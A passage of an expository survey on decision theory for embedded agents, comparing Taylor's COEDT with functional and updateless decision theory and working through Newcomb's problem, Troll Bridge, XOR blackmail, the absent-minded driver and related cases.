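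Taylor later suggested that COEDT might have something like a folk theorem. According to the folk theorems of game theory, threats of punishment can sustain almost any outcome when players meet repeatedly. Even players with identical goals can then get stuck in a bad outcome, much as the chained agent did. COEDT agents meet only once, but their errors can serve as threats.

She gave no proof, but a short argument supports her claim for two players. A player's security level is the lowest expected payoff to which the other can hold it with a randomised strategy fixed in advance. Suppose the players almost always play any single outcome that gives both more than their security levels. With a tiny probability, both instead independently play the strategies that hold each other down, with a little extra randomness so that every action is possible. A player who deviates from the original outcome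 learns that the other is playing the punishing strategy, so it expects roughly its security level at most. Both players therefore prefer the original outcome, so it is a COEDT equilibrium.

Taylor cautioned that the harshest punishments may not be available against everyone at once. This is because an agent that conditions on its own deviation has to consider both worlds in which the others are punishing it and worlds in which it is punishing someone else. The example below is invented, not Taylor's. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

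| | Stay | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Left** | 3, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Right** | 3, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

If both players stay, each could gain by deviating alone, but for every deviation the other player has a reply that leaves the deviator with 0. The column player can answer Left with Left and Right with Right, while the row player can answer Left with Right and Right with Left. This outcome would satisfy the simpler property that the commenter identified in 2015.

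COEDT does not accept it, because every joint deviation that punishes one player rewards the other. When both deviate, their payoffs add up to 5, an average of 2.5 each. When only one deviates, the deviator gets 3. The average payoff to a deviator, weighted by probability over both players' deviations, is therefore at least 2.5. Some deviation by some player must be worth at least that much, while staying is worth about 2, so at least one player wants to deviate however the errors are arranged.

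The example is consistent with the argument for two players, since each player's security level in this game is 2.5. The pair of threats that fails is one in which each player tailors its punishment to the other's exact deviation. With three or more players, the argument may fail because an action that keeps one player's payoff low may raise another's.

### Agents that learn to predict themselves

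COEDT specifies which choices are consistent with a given oracle, but not how agents might arrive at them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents that learn. Each agent starts with a prior over whole universes, including the agent itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. It chooses by EDT, so its action can change its expectations about the other agents.

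They define an embedded equilibrium using the agents' actual policies (their rules for choosing actions) and a separate "dependency distribution" q. Each agent's policy must be a best response when it judges actions as follows:

- If its policy gives an action a positive probability, the agent uses the actual conditional probabilities.
- If its policy never takes the action, the agent uses the conditional probabilities from q.

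This is equivalent to mixing a small share of q into the actual distribution and letting that share shrink to 0, which is close to Taylor's method. But q is part of the problem's description and represents the ways the agents are known to resemble each other, for instance because a designer gave them all the same policy. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium if q gives probability only to mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but not if q treats the players as independent. COEDT has no counterpart to this choice of q, since it allows any series of errors.

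Meulemans and colleagues also prove that every dependency equilibrium can be expressed in their framework as follows. A device draws a joint outcome and tells each player its part, and the players obey. To evaluate a different action, a player uses the conditional probabilities of the dependency equilibrium.

The convergence results concern games that repeat forever, in which agents see each other's past actions and know their own payoffs. Each agent's prior must give some weight to the true universe, and its predictions must give every action a positive probability at every point. After a finite time, the agents are very likely to be close to a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and those beliefs nearly match what it observes. If the agents also share a prior, their behaviour comes close to an embedded equilibrium in the full sense.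 The prior still affects which equilibrium they reach. In one example, the agents end up cooperating only if they initially gave enough weight to the other being an exact copy.

The guarantee is much weaker when agents also have to learn their payoffs or can't see everything the others do. Any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, and since it never departs, it never finds out otherwise. This is a form of the 5-and-10 problem. COEDT solves the original problem of choosing between the $5 and $10 bills, but not the one created by beliefs about how other agents would respond.

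## Choosing between COEDT, functional and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are rivals to COEDT designed for agents facing copies or predictors of themselves. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what the closed box contains, and it usually leaves with $1,000.

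### Supposing that a function had a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function. Let P be the agent's beliefs, x its observation, V its utility and G a graph of what depends on what. The rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" stands for an outside intervention, as in CDT, but it sets the function's output instead of the physical act. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on the same function, so the forecast changes too. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent uses an observation only to select which of the function's outputs to set, and keeps the possibilities that conflict with what it sees.

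Wei Dai had already built a theory around that second idea in forum posts beginning in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response to its observation that looks best from its prior, before taking the observation into account. The first version, UDT1.0, chooses the response to one observation at a time, while UDT1.1 chooses a whole policy, which gives a response to every possible observation.

Unlike COEDT, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory need an account of what would follow if a function's output were different. If a function returns "one box" on some input, it does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for supposing that it returns something else. They assume that the agent already has the graph G, and they describe working out G from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

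The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, considers this gap serious. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he raises three difficulties:

- Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then "if it recommended two, the closed box would be empty" is true, but so is "if it recommended two, the closed box would be full".
- An agent that makes the supposition while remaining sure of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false.
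- If FDT gave a different answer in one problem, it is unclear whether its answers in other problems would stay the same.

### How COEDT avoids the contradiction

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that would condition on the function's output. They set it aside because they lacked a definition of conditional probability that works with false mathematical statements. COEDT is close to this version. The agent's program A asks the oracle a question and returns the answer, so the code alone does not determine the output. The statement "A outputs 0" is true under some of the oracle's tables and false under others, and supposing it contradicts no theorem, even when the tables that make it true have probability 0.

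This removes Schwarz's first two difficulties. The third remains in a new form, because it is still unclear whether the oracle's other answers would change along with this one. That depends on how the oracle's errors are correlated, which Taylor's definition does not specify.

The solution also works only for programs that consult an oracle. The output of an ordinary deterministic program is a mathematical fact, and Taylor listed combining COEDT with uncertainty about such facts as an open problem.

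Taylor's later post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* returns to ordinary programs. It describes a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and then wants to know what would have happened if it had taken Y. Since that code always outputs X, a world where it outputs Y is incoherent. One alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. The robot can reason about what follows if it does Y only while it is still uncertain what it will do. The other alternative, which Taylor had come to prefer, is that a robot that took Y would have had different source code. She thinks UDT fits this view naturally.

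Abram Demski objected that a world in which the robot has different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose the robot has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid 10. The most plausible world in which its code makes it go right might be one where going right pays 100. The robot would then go right for a reason unrelated to its actual situation. Taylor replied that imagining a program built to maximise some quantity picking the option that obviously yields less of it is even stranger. COEDT avoids both suppositions by keeping the code fixed and changing the oracle's answer.

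### Is COEDT a fourth solution to 5-and-10?

Taylor presented COEDT as a fourth way to solve the 5-and-10 problem. Demski replied that it belongs with modal UDT, a proof-based theory that is one of the three older ways.

A modal UDT agent looks for proofs of statements like "if I take the $10, I get $10". If it first proved that it would take the $5, every statement beginning "if I take the $10" would become trivially true, including "if I take the $10, I get nothing". To prevent this, proof-based agents often follow a "chicken rule" and take any action that they prove they won't take. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists and the rule never applies. But the usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so they have non-standard models in which something plays the role of a proof of a contradiction. In those models the rule applies, and the agent takes the bill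 that it doesn't actually take.

According to Demski, modal UDT explores only if arithmetic is inconsistent, while COEDT explores only if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below some infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. He at first worried that Taylor's limits were too artificial for a basic account of rationality, but changed his mind because philosophers had independently reached much the same structure. Karl Popper's axioms treat conditional probability as basic and allow conditions with probability 0, and Vann McGee showed in 1994 that one can translate between these axioms and infinitesimal probabilities. Demski added that infinitesimals alone don't solve decision problems, since one still has to choose the infinitesimal probabilities. He thought Taylor's contribution was a particular way of constructing them.

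He also used COEDT to distinguish what an agent can learn by reasoning from what it can learn only by exploring. Suppose there is some chance that doors of a certain red hide monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed, and that the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that explores will eventually open such a door, but an agent that refuses may never learn that the doors are safe. No theory of conditional probability removes this dilemma, because the missing information is about the world. COEDT shows that 5-and-10 is a different problem, because an agent can work out the value of the $10 by reasoning alone, though before COEDT it could look as if the agent had to explore to learn what the other bill was worth. An agent can therefore take the $10 reliably and still leave the doors shut.

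Taylor left open whether a problem called Troll Bridge would defeat COEDT. In its usual form, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as exploration. The problem can easily be adapted to COEDT. Suppose staying put is worth 1/2, crossing safely is worth 1 and an explosion is worth 0. The troll asks the oracle whether the agent crosses more than half the time, and blows up the bridge if the answer is "no" and the agent crosses.

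In Troll Bridge, the agent always crosses safely under one reflective COD and never crosses under another. Near the second COD, the agent crosses only through a rare error, the troll almost always hears "no", and crossing is worth close to 0. That estimate is accurate at every step toward the limit, so taking limits doesn't rule out never crossing. COEDT solves 5-and-10 because the value of the $10 doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to take it, but the value of crossing in Troll Bridge does depend on how likely the agent is to cross. Demski has since claimed, in a comment on Taylor's later post, that an EDT agent could escape both problems by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. COEDT keeps the ratio definition at every step toward its limits.

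### Copies, genes and cosmic rays

Taylor's post doesn't discuss the remaining standard cases, but her definition settles several of them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against a perfect twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

If an agent and its twin run the same program and make the same oracle query, they look up the same entry in the same table, so their choices match even when the oracle errs. Under every fully mixed COD, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so a COEDT agent cooperates under every reflective COD. This result is stronger than the one for two separate COEDT players, for whom mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

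The guarantee fails if the twin's query names a differently written program that does the same thing. The twin then looks up a different entry, and mutual defection becomes possible again. An FDT agent would still cooperate, provided its graph showed that the two programs compute the same function.

Newcomb's problem works like the twin case if the predictor runs the agent's program and misreports the result 1% of the time. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as in FDT, so the agent takes one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an ordinary EDT agent takes both boxes if it starts out certain that it will, because it can't condition on taking one. COEDT avoids this because it lets the agent condition on an action it is certain not to take.

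In the late-night walk example, where a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for walking, an ordinary EDT agent stays in, but a COEDT agent goes for the walk. The COEDT agent's output depends only on the oracle's table, so if the world program decides by a coin flip who has the gene, the walk is no evidence about the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar observation about the traditional smoking version of the problem. They note that if all the agents followed EDT, none would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to deter them from smoking would not exist.

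The preferred argument against EDT in "Functional Decision Theory" is the Cosmic Ray problem. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, but with a tiny probability a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it decided. If that happens, it must pay $1,000 for a medical check. An EDT agent that almost always takes the $1 takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, so it associates the $100 with a net loss of $900 and keeps taking the $1. The problem is a reply to the view that a little uncertainty about one's own actions rescues EDT.

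COEDT avoids the trap because its agent conditions on its program's output, not on which bill it ends up holding. If the ray has probability r, deciding on the $100 is worth 100 − 1,099r and deciding on the $1 is worth 1 − 901r, so the $100 is better whenever r is below one half. An agent that conditioned on the bill it held would fall into the trap, because as the oracle's errors shrink, the probability of a ray stays the same, and almost every case of holding the $100 is one where a ray has struck.

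### Blackmail, and what to condition on

XOR blackmail tests whether an agent should also condition on what it has observed. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| What the agent conditions on | Expected loss if it pays | Expected loss if it refuses |
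|---|---|---|
| Its response to the letter | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| Its response and the arrival of the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the top row, termites cost $10,000 on average whether or not the agent pays. An agent disposed to pay receives the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, which adds $990 to its average cost, so COEDT refuses, as FDT and UDT do. In the bottom row, there are termites exactly when the agent refuses, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious flaw in EDT, because any competent predictor could collect money by sending carefully chosen good news.

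COEDT is compatible with either row. Taylor's agent queries its oracle about a world program, and the designer chooses where that program starts. If it starts before the letter, the agent gives the updateless answer, and if it starts when the letter arrives, the agent gives the ordinary EDT answer.

The later starting point has another problem when the predictor is perfect. Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes a version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes, a small one holding $100 and a large one that may hold $1,000. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing both full. An agent can therefore never see two full boxes and take both. Demski notes that exploration doesn't help, because the predictor foresees it.

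The oracle's errors don't help either, because under every possible table, an agent that would take both boxes finds the large one empty. The condition "both boxes are full and I take both" therefore has probability 0 even under a fully mixed COD, so the oracle may give any answer about it, even in the limit. Taylor's method repairs conditions that are impossible only because the agent is sure of its choice, but not those that the predictor makes impossible. If the agent conditions only on its response to seeing two full boxes, taking the large box alone is worth $1,000 and taking both is worth at most $100, so it takes only the large box.

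These cases favour the updateless starting point, but Schwarz rejects some of its consequences. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT recommends refusing, because agents who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children will make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A COEDT agent whose father made the same oracle query would also have children if its world program started before its birth, but not if the program took its existence as given.

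### When choosing one step at a time is enough

Taylor had earlier studied how far an agent that updates on its observations can match UDT. She used "memoryless Cartesian environments", in which an agent acts repeatedly but remembers nothing beyond its current observation. Newcomb's problem fits this form if the predictor's simulation counts as one of the places where the agent acts. An agent that sees a full box can then doubt whether the box is real.

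Taylor considered a CDT agent that uses the self-indication assumption, which here means weighting each situation by how often the agent can expect to be in it. The agent compares actions for a single occasion and assumes that it will follow its existing policy on every other. She showed that if this policy is best from the prior, and so one that UDT could choose, the agent never finds an action better than those the policy uses. If there were such an action, making it slightly more likely would raise the policy's expected utility, so the policy could not have been the best.

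The converse fails, as a commenter on *CDT=EDT=UDT* showed. A driver passes two intersections that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected utility is

(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

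Always continuing gives 2, the best possible result, but always leaving also passes the CDT agent's test. A driver who always leaves knows he is at the first intersection, and he expects that if he continued once, he would leave at the second and get 0. Always leaving is a local maximum, since expected utility falls from 1 at p = 0 to 7/8 at p = 1/4 before rising to 2 at p = 1.

Caspar Oesterheld found a related result for EDT. His agent uses the self-sampling assumption, which splits each history's probability equally among the times the agent makes its current observation in that history. The agent also assumes that it makes the same choice each of those times, so it continues at both intersections. Dai concluded that UDT1.0 coordinates best, followed by this form of EDT and then CDT with self-indication, because the EDT agent coordinates only across occasions that look the same.

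Under COEDT, the driver also continues at both intersections. Both use the same entry in the table, so he either continues twice and gets 2 or leaves at once and gets 1. COEDT has no such guarantee when different observations lead to different queries, and its agents can get stuck, as the chained agent did with the three bills. UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once. A COEDT agent could do the same with an oracle that compared complete policies, and it would then differ from UDT1.1 mainly in how it evaluates the policies it rejects.

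### A prior that never reaches zero

Another way to avoid dividing by zero is to have the agent give every action a probability above 0. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, takes this approach with a variant of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI predicts what it will observe but treats its own actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth's agent predicts both its observations and its actions, using a prior built with an ordinary reflective oracle. It then takes the next action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it. The prior gives every finite history of actions and observations a probability above 0, so these conditional expectations always exist.

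These estimates may not be accurate, however. As the agent becomes sure of its habits, the probability of other actions can get very close to 0, and Wyeth leaves open what happens then. COEDT uses a limit to estimate the value of an action the agent never takes, while Wyeth's agent relies on whatever its prior assumed about cases it has hardly ever encountered.

The "sink or swim" example shows the danger. An agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. Once it jumps into the water, it can choose to swim or sink. Say that arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it is more than 90% sure that it would then swim. If it starts out less sure, it never jumps and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned the whole sequence in advance would not have this problem, but it would have to assume that it controls its later actions.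 Wyeth wants to avoid that assumption because damage to the agent's hardware could make it false.

Wyeth tried to show that modest self-trust is enough. His theorem was that an agent in a deterministic environment performs almost as well as possible if it is nearly certain how the environment works and nearly certain that it will keep choosing by the same rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken. He had assumed in the proof that the agent's later choices would be close to the best available, but the agent may underestimate actions it doesn't expect to take. He suggests that a kind of reflective oracle designed to help agents cooperate might repair the argument, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.
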